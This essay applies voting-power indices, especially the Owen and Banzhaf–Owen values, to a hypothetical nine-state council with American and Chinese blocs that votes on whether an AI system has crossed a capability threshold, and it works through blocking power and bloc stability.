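# Alliance blocs and correlated votes: who could block a finding that AI has crossed a capability threshold

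## Votes on AI threshold findings and what standard power indices assume

A threshold finding is a formal decision that an AI system has reached a capability level named in an agreement. The finding triggers an agreed consequence, such as a halt to training. For example, the threshold might be that a system can copy itself to new machines without human help, or carry out cyberattacks of a certain severity. Some proposals for governing frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) would give states a say in these findings. It would then matter how many states are needed to adopt a finding and how few can block one.

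Game theorists and political scientists study such questions with voting-power indices, which measure how much a single member of a voting body can affect its decisions. The standard indices do not account for alliances, which is a large omission for a body that would include both the United States and China along with their allies. Four states that each hold one of nine votes look weak individually, but if they always vote together, they may be able to block any finding they oppose.

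### Why states might vote on a technical question

For now, companies set most capability thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) recounts that sixteen AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI Safety Summit, and that companies have since published frameworks that tie particular capabilities to responses such as pausing deployment. Governments promised less in the Seoul Ministerial Statement, where they recognised a role in "identifying thresholds" beyond which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without mitigation (quoted in CFG's *AI risk thresholds*). Threshold definitions remain largely qualitative, and the OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that even the term "capability threshold" has no universally accepted meaning.

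A loose definition leaves room for argument about whether a system meets it. Limits on computing power avoid much of that argument because an inspector can count operations. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They would prefer to limit what the trained system can do, but nobody can confidently predict a new model's abilities before training it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that no specification of capability levels is robust enough to withstand a developer who is trying to get round it. An agreement that sets a capability threshold therefore also needs somebody to judge when a system has crossed it.

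Experts are the obvious choice to judge whether AI has crossed a threshold. Finke considers an expert council for a closely related decision, when to relax a limit on AI development, and identifies two reasons governments could disagree with it. They might weigh the dangers differently, for example by caring more about mass unemployment and less about AI systems that escape control, or they might be more or less cautious than the experts. In either case, governments would see the council's judgement as a limit on their sovereignty and would be less likely to join the agreement.

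A second motive, which has little to do with expertise, is to avoid the losses from a halt to training. These would presumably fall mostly on the states with the largest AI industries. A government voting on whether a system has a dangerous capability knows that a yes vote could lead to a halt, so its vote is unlikely to reflect the technical evidence alone.

No international body appears to vote yet on whether AI has crossed a capability threshold. In September 2026 twenty-two leaders, none of them American or Chinese, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which the President of the Republic of Finland published. They asked UN members only to "explore creating" an institution that could, among other things, bring states together when a system crosses a capability threshold. The published treaty drafts mostly leave the finding itself to specialists. Scher and colleagues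 would have a technical body order pauses, which the United States or China could veto. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) would have an expert committee decide, if necessary, when artificial general intelligence has arrived. A direct vote of states on a finding is therefore hypothetical, though not remote, because a veto over the experts would already give some states the power to undo their finding.

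The effect of blocking a finding depends on what happens when the vote fails. If a yes vote is needed to stop training, a failed vote lets training continue past the point at which the agreement was supposed to interrupt it. States that want to carry on therefore do not need a majority, only enough refusals to defeat the finding. They need not agree on why they refuse. One may doubt the evidence, another may fear for its industry, and a third may want more time. If training instead required the members' permission, the same refusals would keep it from starting. Scher and colleagues use a permission rule of this sort for mid-sized training runs, which cannot begin until American and Chinese inspectors have both approved them.

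### A model council

A hypothetical council of nine members with one vote each is small enough to compare different methods by hand. The members are the United States and three allies, China and two allies, and two unaligned states. Adopting a finding takes six votes, or two-thirds. That majority is realistic, since Forethought uses it for major decisions and If Anyone Builds It's *Article IV*, another draft treaty text, uses it for exemptions from its limits on training.

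Mathematically, the council is a simple game: a set of members and a rule that classifies every possible group of them, or coalition, as winning or losing. A coalition wins if its members' yes votes are enough to adopt a decision. The number of votes required is the quota, here six. The full membership wins, the empty coalition loses, and adding members to a winning coalition never makes it lose. The model treats any member that does not vote yes, including one that abstains, as voting no.

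Nine members can vote yes or no in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The yes side has six members in 84 of these, seven in 36, eight in 9, and all nine in 1. That makes 130 winning coalitions.

A blocking coalition is a set of members whose refusal is enough to stop a decision. With nine members and a quota of six, any four members can block and no three can. The American group has four members, enough to block if they all refuse, while the Chinese group has three and needs one more member to refuse with it.

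Leech (2002), in *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*, uses the term more narrowly, for a coalition that can stop a decision but cannot carry one. In the council, those are the groups of four and five. This definition helps show how often the council deadlocks. Because the quota is more than half the votes, two groups with no members in common can never both win, so the council cannot adopt two contradictory decisions. But it can easily fail to reach a decision, since neither side has six votes in 252 of the 512 possible divisions.

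### Shapley–Shubik: counting orders

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published their index in 1954. Imagine that the members join a coalition in favour of a finding one at a time. At some point the coalition has enough votes, and the member whose arrival turned it from losing to winning is the pivotal member. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal:

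φᵢ = Σ s! (n − s − 1)! / n!

Here n is the number of members, and the sum runs over every losing coalition S, with s members, that becomes winning when member i joins it. The factor s! counts the orders in which the members of S could arrive before i, and (n − s − 1)! counts the orders in which the rest could follow.

In the council, the sixth member to arrive is always pivotal. For any given member, there are 56 ways to choose the five who came before, and each choice allows 5! × 3! = 720 orders. Each member is therefore pivotal in 40,320 of the 9! = 362,880 possible orders, or exactly 1/9. Symmetry gives the same answer, since all nine members have equal votes. The longer calculation is useful because methods that allow for alliances change which of those orders count, or how much.

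### Banzhaf and Coleman: counting votes

The second classical measure ignores order. John Banzhaf gave it its name, although, as Leech notes, Lionel Penrose had invented it earlier. Fix one member and let the other eight vote in every possible way. The member is decisive, or has a swing, whenever the others' yes votes fall just short and its own vote settles the matter. Writing ηᵢ for the number of swings that member i has, the Banzhaf measure is

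β′ᵢ = ηᵢ / 2ⁿ⁻¹

On the council a member is decisive when exactly five of the other eight vote yes. This happens in 56 of 256 cases, so the measure is 0.219. (Many authors rescale the figures to add up to one, which here gives 1/9 again, but the rescaled version cannot show whether members as a group have gained or lost power when the rules change.)

James Coleman saw that a single number of this kind mixes two abilities that a demanding quota pulls apart, the ability to stop a decision and the ability to bring one about. With ω for the number of winning coalitions, his measures are

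preventive power = ηᵢ / ω

initiative power = ηᵢ / (2ⁿ − ω)

Preventive power is the share of winning coalitions that would lose if the member withdrew. Initiative power is the share of losing coalitions that would win if the member joined. Each state on the council has a preventive power of 56/130 = 0.431 and an initiative power of 56/382 = 0.147. By these measures, a state has almost three times as much power to block a finding as to get one passed.

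A preventive power of 0.431 means that a state could defeat 56 of the 130 possible winning coalitions by withdrawing, not that it can block at will 43 percent of the time. Withdrawing defeats a coalition only if the state belongs to it and the coalition has no votes to spare. There are 84 coalitions of exactly six, and each state belongs to 56 of them. The other 46 winning coalitions have seven or more members and would survive the loss of any one. A state with a true veto would have a preventive power of 1.

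Coleman also measured the body's power to act, ω / 2ⁿ, which is the share of all possible yes/no vote combinations that pass a motion. For the council this is 130/512, about one in four. With a quota of five instead of six, it would be one in two, and each member's preventive and initiative power would both equal 0.273, so the gap between those two measures comes entirely from requiring a sixth vote.

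The International Monetary Fund (IMF) weights votes by financial contribution and requires 85 percent of the votes for its most important decisions. In 1999 the United States held just over 17 percent, enough for a veto. When the Fund was being planned, John Maynard Keynes warned that such a rule would obstruct changes the Americans wanted as much as changes they opposed. Leech calculated power indices for the 1999 voting weights and found that Keynes was right, because the 85 percent requirement left the United States with little power beyond its veto. Likewise, a state that insists on a high quota for threshold findings, so that nobody can impose a halt on it, would make it harder to impose one on its rivals.

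Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *A Priori Voting Power*, distinguish power as influence over whether a decision passes from power as an expected share of a prize that the winners divide. A halt to training applies to members whether they voted for or against it, so the winners have no prize to divide. For threshold findings, this favours the Banzhaf and Coleman measures, which concern influence. The Shapley–Shubik index is still useful because two of the main methods for including alliances and policy positions, the Owen value and the Shapley–Owen index, are built on it.

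### What the counts leave out

All the figures so far measure a priori power, which is voting power computed from the rules alone, with no information on who tends to agree with whom. A posteriori power also takes into account blocs, preferences or observed voting patterns. Leaving this information out requires assumptions about behaviour, and the two classical indices make different assumptions.

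The Shapley–Shubik index gives every order of joining the same weight. An order that starts with the United States, a Chinese ally, an American ally and then China counts as much as one in which each camp joins together. Only 3,456 of the 362,880 orders, or one in 105, keep the four American-side members next to each other and do the same for the three Chinese-side members. Anyone who believes that allies move together should give those orders more weight, which changes the index. In the extreme case, everyone knows how willing each state is to accept a finding, so there is only one order, from most to least willing. The sixth state in that order then has an index of 1 and the other eight have 0, even though the voting rule is the same.

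The Banzhaf measure gives equal weight to every way the other members could divide their votes. This is equivalent to assuming that each of them is equally likely to vote yes or no, independently of the rest. Coleman's two measures use the same count. The assumptions of equal probability and independence fail in different ways.

Suppose first that states vote independently, but the evidence is strong, so each votes yes with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. The council then adopts the finding about 99 percent of the time. Members still have equal power, but each is decisive in only 3.3 percent of cases, down from 21.9 percent.

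Dropping independence has a different effect, which is larger for some members than others and bears directly on blocking. If each member votes independently and is equally likely to approve or refuse, the four members of the American group all refuse one time in sixteen. If they vote as one, they all refuse one time in two, even though each state is no more likely to refuse than before. Whenever all four refuse, the finding fails however the other five members vote.

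The count of swings has the same problem. The United States is decisive in 56 cases, but in 45 of them its three allies split among themselves. If those allies always vote alike, none of those 45 cases can occur, so the figure of 0.219 does not measure American power in this council.

In *Power Relations in the International Monetary Fund*, Leech (1998) examined what would happen if the fifteen countries then in the European Union voted as a single bloc. Together they held 28 percent of the votes in 1996, but as a bloc they would have had almost 40 percent of the voting power, partly at the expense of the United States.

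None of this makes the a priori figures wrong. Someone who drafts a charter may not know who will sit on the council in twenty years, or may think it improper to design the rules around current alliances. Scholars still dispute whether a priori indices should guide institutional design at all. Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis objected that we can learn nothing about actual decisions in the European Union from indices that ignore preferences, while Leech replies that the indices are tools for designing institutions and were never meant to model behaviour.

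International bodies often avoid voting, which is a more practical reason to doubt that power indices apply. The IMF rarely calls a vote, and its members prefer to talk until they reach a consensus. Leech argues that formal voting strength still matters because members know how a vote would go and bargain accordingly. This seems plausible for threshold findings too. A group that could certainly block a finding may never have to, if the other members expect the refusals and do not put the finding to a vote.

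Measuring a posteriori rather than a priori power requires information about the members, and methods differ in what information they add. One option is to add a list of fixed blocs, groups whose members always vote together. In the council, the United States and its three allies would form one bloc, and China and its two allies another. The Owen value starts from such a list. This approach needs very little data, but it cannot represent an ally that votes with its bloc only some of the time.

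Another approach gives each state a position on one or more policy dimensions, such as how readily it accepts international limits on technology. States with similar positions tend to vote together even without promising to, and an ally whose position is between the two camps can vote against its partners on some questions. In Shapley–Owen indices, such positions determine which orders of joining a coalition are likely.

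Statistical correlation measures how much more often two states vote alike than they would by chance. A model that uses it replaces independent coin flips with flips that tend to match, and does not need a list of blocs or a map of positions. This allows for loose alliances, such as three allies that usually, but not always, follow the United States. This approach also needs the most evidence. Nine members make 36 pairs, and since no body has yet voted on threshold findings, any estimate of how often those pairs agree has to come from votes on other subjects.

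## The Owen value: power when states vote in fixed blocs

A list of blocs is the least information about alliances that an analyst can add to the voting rules. The standard way to use such a list comes from the game theorist Guillermo Owen's 1977 paper, *Values of Games with a Priori Unions*. It modified the Shapley value to allow for players who, for personal or political reasons, are more likely to act together than others. The Shapley value extends the Shapley–Shubik index to games in which a coalition can be worth any amount, instead of simply winning or losing. Owen's version, now called the Owen value, still has members join a coalition one at a time and credits the pivotal member, and differs only in which orders of joining count.

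### How the value is built

The first step is to divide the members into blocs, with each member in exactly one. A state with no allies forms a bloc of one. The model council then has four blocs: the American side, the Chinese side and the two unaligned states, each on its own.

Next, we arrange the four blocs in random order, with every order equally likely, and then arrange the members within each bloc the same way. This gives a queue of nine states in which allies always stay together. The states join the coalition in that order, and the one that brings the sixth vote is pivotal. A state's Owen value is the share of all possible queues in which it is pivotal.

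The four blocs can arrive in 4! = 24 orders, and their members can be arranged within them in 4! × 3! = 144 ways. The resulting 3,456 orders are the same 1 in 105 of all possible orders that keep both camps together, and the Owen value gives the rest no weight. *Applied cooperative game theory* (Wiese, 2010) works through the smallest interesting case, three players of whom two are allied. Four of the six possible orders count in that case, because the third player can never come between the two allies.

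As a formula, the value of member i is

Owᵢ = Σ [ r! (m − r − 1)! / m! ] × [ t! (p − t − 1)! / p! ]

Here m is the number of blocs and p is the number of members in i's bloc. R is a set of r other blocs that have joined in full before i, and T is a set of t other members of i's bloc that have joined before i. The sum runs over every pair of R and T whose combined votes lose without i and win with it. The first factor is the Shapley–Shubik weight for i's bloc among all the blocs, and the second is the same kind of weight for i among the members of its bloc.

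If every state is a bloc of one, the second factor is always 1 and the formula gives the ordinary Shapley–Shubik index. It gives the same answer if all nine states form a single bloc, because the bloc then has no outsiders to bargain with.

### The conditions behind the formula

Owen also showed that his formula is the only one that meets five conditions. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, list them:

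- *Efficiency.* The members' values add up to what the full membership can achieve, which in a vote is 1.
- *Null player.* A member whose vote can never change the result gets zero, however powerful its allies are.
- *Symmetry within blocs.* Two partners that contribute equally to every coalition get equal values.
- *Symmetry between blocs.* Two blocs that are interchangeable in the game among blocs get equal totals.
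- *Additivity.* The values for two games added together are the sums of the values for each.

Additivity is the hardest axiom to interpret for voting because the sum of two voting games is not a voting game. A coalition that wins both would be worth 2 rather than 1. In 1975, Pradeep Dubey dealt with the same difficulty for the Shapley–Shubik index by replacing additivity with a "transfer" condition.

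Symmetry between blocs has the most political content, because it counts each bloc as one negotiator whatever its size. If a finding needed all nine votes, the four blocs would be equally necessary and each would get 1/4. An unaligned state would keep the full 1/4, a Chinese-side state would have 1/12, and an American-side state would have only 1/16, although any of the nine could stop the finding alone. A weaker version of this condition is enough, as He and colleagues show, when combined with another condition on when values stay the same from one game to the next. The weaker version requires equal totals only for two blocs so dependent on each other that no member of either contributes anything unless every member of the other has joined. No two blocs in the council are that dependent.

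The Owen values of a bloc's members always add up to the bloc's Shapley value in the quotient game, the smaller voting game in which each bloc is a single player. The calculation for the council can therefore start with four players instead of nine.

### The council with two blocs

In the quotient game, the American bloc holds 4 votes, the Chinese bloc holds 3 and the two unaligned states hold 1 each. A coalition still needs six votes to win, and five of the sixteen coalitions have them. Four contain both the American and the Chinese bloc, with neither, one or both of the unaligned states. The fifth is the American bloc with both unaligned states. No coalition wins without the American bloc, because the other five states together are one vote short.

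The American bloc is pivotal in 14 of the 24 orders in which the blocs can arrive. It is pivotal in all twelve orders where it comes third or last, because any two of the other blocs bring at least the two votes it lacks. It is also pivotal in the two orders where it comes second, right after China's bloc. China's bloc is pivotal in the six orders where it arrives after the American bloc but not last. Each of the two unaligned states is pivotal in two orders, where it comes third and the American bloc and the other unaligned state have already arrived.

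The blocs' values are therefore 14/24 = 7/12 for the American side, 6/24 = 1/4 for the Chinese side and 1/12 for each unaligned state. Members of a bloc have equal votes, so they split its value equally. Each American-side state gets 7/48, or 0.146, and each of the other five states gets 1/12, or 0.083. Without blocs, each of the nine had 0.111.

| | Votes | Share of votes | Bloc's total Owen value | Owen value of each state | Bloc's preventive power |
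|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American bloc | 4 | 0.444 | 0.583 | 0.146 | 1 |
| Chinese bloc | 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.6 |
| Each unaligned state | 1 | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.2 |

China's bloc has a third of the votes but only a quarter of the power. Once the American bloc has agreed to a finding, only two more votes are needed. The two unaligned states can supply them together, and so can China's bloc, whose third vote is surplus. As a result, a state in China's bloc has no more power by this measure than an unaligned one.

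The last column matters most for blocking. It counts the five winning coalitions of the quotient game, all of which need the American bloc. That bloc therefore has a veto, which can't be inferred from its Owen value of 0.583. A bloc with a veto can still have far less than all the power, because it cannot pass anything alone and must share credit for any success with the blocs that join it.

China's bloc can defeat three of the five coalitions by leaving them. Each of the two unaligned states can defeat only one, the coalition in which the American bloc relies on both of them.

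China's 0.6 also depends on the American side voting as a bloc. If China's side voted as a bloc while the other six states each decided separately, there would be 43 winning coalitions, and China's bloc could defeat 41 of them, or 95 percent. A finding could pass over its refusal only if all six other governments independently agreed. When the American side also votes as a bloc, only three separate decisions have to go the same way. Voting as a bloc gives the United States and its allies a veto, but it also makes a refusal by China's side easier to override.

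### Dividing a bloc's share among its members

In a council of equals, partners in a bloc split their total equally. In general, the split depends on bargaining within the bloc. *A New Procedure to Calculate the Owen Value* (Giménez and Puente, 2017) describes the procedure in two steps. First, the blocs play the quotient game and each receives its Shapley value. Then each group of partners inside a bloc claims what it would receive from dealing with the other blocs if the rest of its own bloc were absent.

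If three of the four American-side states drop out, only six votes remain (the fourth state's, the three from China's bloc and the two unaligned states'), so a finding needs them all. China's bloc votes as one, so four players are equally necessary, and the lone American-side state can claim 1/4 of the power. Two American-side states could claim 5/12 between them, three could claim 1/2, and all four could claim 7/12. The first state to join therefore adds 3/12, the second 2/12, and the third and fourth 1/12 each. Each state adds an average of 7/48 across all the orders in which the four could join.

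The claims are hypothetical, because a state could get 1/4 only if its partners stood aside. Four such claims would add up to 1, more than the 7/12 that the bloc has to divide. The procedure divides the bloc's power equally when partners have equal votes. When some have more votes than others, as in the IMF, it determines each partner's share.

An older extension of the Shapley value, from *Cooperative Games with Coalition Structures* (Aumann and Drèze, 1974), has no bargaining between blocs. It treats each bloc as a separate game, in which members divide only what their bloc can obtain by itself. No bloc in the council has six votes, so all nine states would get zero. This approach suits groups that operate separately, but it cannot describe an alliance inside a voting body, because such an alliance exists to influence decisions that involve everyone. *On the Payoff Mechanisms in Peer-Assisted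 Services with Multiple Content Providers* (2011) compares Owen's blocs to labour unions, whose members join to improve their position in dividing what the whole group produces.

### The Banzhaf–Owen variant

Owen later applied the same two-level structure to the Banzhaf measure. The result, the Banzhaf–Owen value, ignores the order of joining at both levels. It is the number of pairs of R and T in which i's vote is decisive, divided by the number of all such pairs:

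BOᵢ = (decisive pairs) / (2ᵐ⁻¹ × 2ᵖ⁻¹)

The other three blocs (China's bloc and the two unaligned states, each counted as its own bloc) can vote in 8 ways, and the United States' three partners, voting individually, can also vote in 8 ways, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 combinations. The United States is decisive when the others cast exactly five yes votes. If China's bloc votes yes, it supplies three of them, and the other two must come from the three partners and the two unaligned states, which can happen in ten ways. If China's bloc votes no, all five of those states must vote yes, which can happen in one way. The United States is therefore decisive in 11 of the 64 combinations, or 0.172, compared with 0.219 when all the states vote separately.

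A Chinese-side state is decisive only if the American bloc votes yes and exactly one of four single votes is also yes, which has a probability of 4/32 = 0.125. An unaligned state is decisive only if the American bloc votes yes, the Chinese bloc votes no and the other unaligned state votes yes, which also has a probability of 0.125.

| | Shapley–Shubik, no blocs | Owen | Banzhaf, no blocs | Banzhaf–Owen |
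|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-side state | 0.111 | 0.146 | 0.219 | 0.172 |
| Chinese-side state | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.219 | 0.125 |
| Unaligned state | 0.111 | 0.083 | 0.219 | 0.125 |

The two methods seem to conflict on whether the alliances strengthen an American-side state. Its power rises by almost a third under the Owen value and falls by about a fifth under the Banzhaf–Owen value. The main reason is that Owen values always add up to 1, so a loss for some members must be a gain for others. Banzhaf–Owen values have no fixed total, so they can all fall together. They do here because votes cast in groups of three or four are less likely to leave the count at exactly five. Both methods rank the states in the same order. An American-side state has 1.75 times the power of any other state under the Owen value and 1.375 times under the Banzhaf–Owen value.

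The choice between the Owen and Banzhaf–Owen values depends on the question. *On the influence of dependent features in classification problems* (2024) describes the Shapley and Owen values as ways to distribute what a group achieves, and the Banzhaf and Banzhaf–Owen values as tools for ranking. In voting, the Owen value suits questions about bargaining, such as what share each state can expect if supporters of a finding have concessions to hand out. The Banzhaf–Owen value concerns influence, meaning how often a state's own vote would decide the result. *The impact of the European Union's enlargement with the Western Balkans* (2025) follows Felsenthal and Machover in making the same distinction between the original Shapley and Banzhaf indices, and influence is again the better fit for threshold findings. Neither value measures a bloc's ability to block a finding, which is measured by the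 preventive power of the whole bloc.

Banzhaf–Owen values still need careful reading. Laruelle and Valenciano (2004), in *On The Meaning Of Owen–Banzhaf Coalitional Value In Voting Situations*, point out that working out how likely a voter is to be crucial requires an estimate of how probable each division of the votes is, as well as the voting rule. For the Banzhaf–Owen value, that estimate changes with the state under study. Alonso–Meijide, Casas–Méndez and colleagues (2015), in *The Owen and Banzhaf-Owen values revisited*, recall the earlier proof that a member's value equals its Banzhaf value in a game whose players are the individual members of its own bloc and each of the other blocs as a single unit. The figure for the United States thus assumes a council where China's side votes as one and America's allies each decide for themselves. The figure for China assumes the reverse, and no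 real council could behave in both ways at once.

This also explains why the American-side values add up to 11/16, although the bloc as a single player is decisive in only 5/8 of cases. Alonso–Meijide and colleagues trace the difference between the two methods to what happens when members merge. Under the Banzhaf–Owen value, two partners that merge get the sum of their separate values. If the United States absorbed one ally's vote, the merged member would have 22/64, twice 11/64. But the merger would lower each of the two remaining allies from 11/64 to 10/64, so the sums stop matching once more than two partners combine. Under either method, the merger doesn't affect the values of states outside the bloc, because the four American-side votes still move together.

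A hybrid avoids the mismatch by using Banzhaf's weights between blocs and Shapley's within them. It gives each American-side state 5/32, or 0.156, and every other state 0.125.

### Computing the values for larger bodies

Blocs reduce the calculation for the council from 256 divisions of the other members' votes to 64. Large bodies still have too many combinations to check one by one. For a member of a forty-state bloc in a body with thirty blocs, there are 2⁶⁸, or about 300 billion billion. Symmetry removes most of this work if every state has one vote, but it does not help if votes are weighted, as in the IMF.

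*Dynamic Programming for Computing Power Indices for Weighted Voting Games with Precoalitions* (2021) gives exact algorithms for both values and for the hybrid. They count how many coalitions reach each total number of votes, without listing the coalitions. Start with one empty coalition that has zero votes, then add the blocs one at a time. Each new bloc with w votes adds the old count at x − w to the count at x. For the United States, adding China's bloc and the two unaligned states produces these counts:

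| Votes from other blocs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of coalitions | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Adding America's three allies in the same way gives 11 coalitions with exactly five votes, as before. Computing the Owen value requires breaking the counts down further by the number of blocs and partners, because its weights depend on those numbers.

The basic counting step takes time proportional to the number of players times the quota, so it works well unless the quota is enormous. The problem is NP-hard in general, meaning nobody knows a method that is fast for every set of weights. Molinero and Blasco (2020), in *Coalitional Power Indices Applied to Voting Systems*, had already published a slower algorithm of the same type. They estimated that for China's National People's Congress, which has almost 3,000 seats, their algorithm would be faster than plain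 enumeration once there were more than 24 players.

Random sampling gives an approximate answer, which is often enough. Each draw puts the states in a random queue that keeps the blocs together and records which state is pivotal. With 10,000 draws, the estimate for an American-side state in the council would have a standard error of about 0.0035, small enough to tell 0.146 from 0.111. *Assessing systematic sampling in estimating the Banzhaf-Owen value* examines a sampling scheme for the Banzhaf-Owen value rather than the Owen value.

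### Extensions from 2025

Two recent variants change which coalitions can count. The first, the Diversity Owen value, gives a coalition no credit unless it includes enough members of specified groups. Sylvain Béal and co-authors introduced it in 2025, and He, Shan and Sun (2025) found and corrected logical flaws in the proofs that its axioms determine a unique formula. A drafter could use it to examine a council where a finding needs six votes, including at least one from each of the two large blocs. The American bloc could no longer win with only the unaligned states. Each large bloc would have half the power, and the unaligned states would have none.

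*Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) counts only the smallest winning coalitions, first among blocs and then within them. In the council's quotient game, the smallest winning coalition is the American bloc with China's. Each bloc gets half the power, so an American-side state gets 1/8 and a Chinese-side state, which shares its half with fewer partners, gets 1/6. An unaligned state gets zero. The reasoning behind the index comes from the formation of governments, where winners keep their number small so that each gets more of the spoils. States that want a halt to hold would instead welcome extra votes, so the index is a poor guide to threshold findings.

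### Where the assumptions strain

The formula takes the blocs as given, so it cannot show whether the states would form them, and its results are sensitive to mistakes in assigning states to blocs. Suppose one of the two unaligned states really belongs with the United States. The blocs then have 5, 3 and 1 members, and the American bloc needs only one partner, either China's bloc or the remaining unaligned state. The remaining unaligned state's value doubles from 0.083 to 0.167, while the value of each state in China's bloc falls to 0.056. Reclassifying one doubtful state therefore changes the results more than introducing blocs did.

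Some states are hard to classify because they belong to several groups. A government might follow Washington on security and a regional trade group on technology exports, but a partition allows it only one bloc. *A Characterized Softmax for Distributing Standing Across Multiple Affiliations* (2026) notes that even versions of Owen's model with partial participation in coalitions keep this restriction. Palestini (2005), in *Reformulation of Some Power Indices in Weighted Voting Games*, mentions one way around it, the "configuration value", which María Josune Albizuri and co-authors designed for blocs that can overlap. It still needs a list of every relevant group, which for threshold findings would be harder to compile than a list of allies.

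The Owen value assumes stricter discipline than Owen's original motivation requires. He wrote of players who are more likely to act together, but in his construction members can bargain inside only one bloc at a time, while every other bloc joins in full or not at all. As Mascareñas-Pazos and colleagues note, part of one bloc can never make a deal with part of another. The council has 84 coalitions of exactly six states, and 54 of them include some but not all members of each camp. One example is the United States, two of its allies, one Chinese ally and the two unaligned states. The Owen value gives no credit for completing any of those 54.

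The all-or-nothing rule may be acceptable for a council that divides into two camps. It is less acceptable for a finding that rests on technical evidence, because a worried ally of China and a sceptical ally of the United States might each break with their side. Other methods drop the rule, including those in *Cohesion-Sensitive Power Indices* (2026), which weight coalitions by how cohesive they are.

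Finally, the Owen value gives the United States and its smallest ally equal power, 7/48 each, because they are in the same bloc and each has one vote. If the United States in practice decides how all four members vote, it has the whole bloc's power, 7/12, and its allies have none.

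## When forming a bloc pays, and who inside it holds the power

The Owen value takes a list of blocs as given, but governments decide for themselves whether to vote together. The United States and its allies would presumably vote as a bloc on threshold findings only while they expected to gain from it. Using the Owen value to calculate each state's power under every possible arrangement of blocs can help show which arrangements the states would prefer.

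In *Endogenous Formation of Coalitions*, Hart and Kurz (1983) first work out what each player can expect in a given coalition structure, a division of all the players into blocs. They then ask which structures are stable, meaning that no group of players would want to break away and regroup.

### What each side gains from voting as one

In the model council, each side can vote as a bloc or let its members vote separately. The table gives the combined Shapley–Shubik power of each side's members in each of the four cases, counting a bloc as a single player.

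| | American side (4 states) | Chinese side (3 states) | Each unaligned state |
|---|---|---|---|
| No blocs | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
| American bloc only | 0.667 | 0.200 | 0.067 |
| Chinese bloc only | 0.381 | 0.429 | 0.095 |
| Both blocs | 0.583 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

In the second row, the six players are the American bloc and five single states. The bloc brings the sixth vote unless it arrives first or second, so it is pivotal in four of its six possible positions. In the third row, the players are China's bloc and six single states. China's bloc is pivotal in three of its seven possible positions, those where three, four or five states have arrived before it.

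Forming a bloc raises the American side's power from 0.444 to 0.667 if China's side votes separately, and from 0.381 to 0.583 if China's side votes as a bloc. China's side also gains from forming a bloc, from 0.333 to 0.429 if the American side votes separately and from 0.200 to 0.250 if it votes as a bloc. If the two sides cared only about this index, both would form blocs. But China's side would then have 0.250, less than the 0.333 it had when everyone voted separately. The unaligned states would also lose power, and only the American side would gain.

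Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, describes a purer version of this trap. Nine voters decide by simple majority, and with no blocs each has a Banzhaf measure of 0.273. Three voters then agree to cast all their votes for whatever most of them prefer. Their power rises to 0.391, while that of the other six falls to 0.156. The six respond by forming two blocs of three, which raises their own power but leaves all nine voters with 0.250, less than they had without blocs.

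Gelman's blocs are equal in size, but the council's are not, and the side with four votes gains a veto that is worth more to it than what it loses when the other side responds. China's side and the unaligned states would therefore have reason to support rules that make bloc voting difficult, such as a secret ballot, and the American side would have reason to oppose them.

A bloc can grow too large to serve its members well, because each member then has too little say over how the bloc votes. For a single bloc among many independent voters, Gelman puts the best size at about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters, which would be about 19 states in a body of 190 deciding by simple majority.

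### Whether the blocs would hold

A state that considers leaving its bloc has to guess what the others will do next. Hart and Kurz distinguished four versions of this guess, which Abe (2019), in *Stable Coalition Structures*, restates in simpler form:

- *α-stability.* A group breaks away only if it can choose an arrangement that benefits all its members however everyone else regroups.
- *β-stability.* A group breaks away if, for each way that everyone else could regroup, it has some arrangement that benefits all its members.
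- *γ-stability.* The group expects the partners it abandons to split up into single states.
- *δ-stability.* The group expects the partners it abandons to stay together.

If a single American ally leaves its bloc, it loses voting power whether the other three members stay together or split up in response. If they stay together, the council has two blocs of three and three single states. The ally's power drops from 0.146 to 0.100, and the American bloc's power falls from 0.583 to 0.35, the same as that of China's bloc. If they split up, the ally's power drops to 0.095.

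But the American veto depends on all four members staying in the bloc. If one leaves, there are ten winning coalitions of blocs and single states, and the American bloc can defeat eight of them by withdrawing, so its preventive power falls from 1 to 0.8. A finding can then pass despite the bloc's opposition if China's bloc, both unaligned states and the former ally all vote yes. Opponents of the veto would need to persuade only one government to leave, and they could offer it trade or access to technology to make up for the 0.046 it would lose.

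Larger regroupings are a bigger problem for the theory. The four American-side states and the two unaligned states together have six votes, enough to decide every finding. If they formed one bloc and shared power equally, each would have 1/6 (0.167), compared with 0.146 for an American-side state and 0.083 for an unaligned one now. All six would gain whatever China's side did, so the two-bloc council fails even α-stability, the easiest of the four tests to pass. Other groups of six would also gain, such as one made up of the three states on China's side, the two unaligned states and one American ally. No division of the nine states gives any of them more than 1/6, so once such a bloc existed, none of its members could do better by leaving.

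A government protected by an American security treaty is unlikely to join China's bloc just to raise its index from 0.146 to 0.167. Voting power can explain why existing allies would coordinate their votes, but it is a poor guide to which states become allies. The calculation is more informative about the two unaligned states, which have fewer commitments to give up. The American bloc has reason to admit both of them or neither. If only one joined, each member of the enlarged bloc would have an index of 0.133, which is less than the existing members have now.

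### Annexation and alliance

These figures divide a bloc's power equally among members with equal votes. *Annexations and Alliances* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) distinguishes two ways a bloc can reach its decisions. In an annexation, one voter takes over the votes of others and uses them in its own interest, like a shareholder who buys out others. In an alliance, the members keep their own views and agree on an internal voting rule for deciding how the whole bloc votes.

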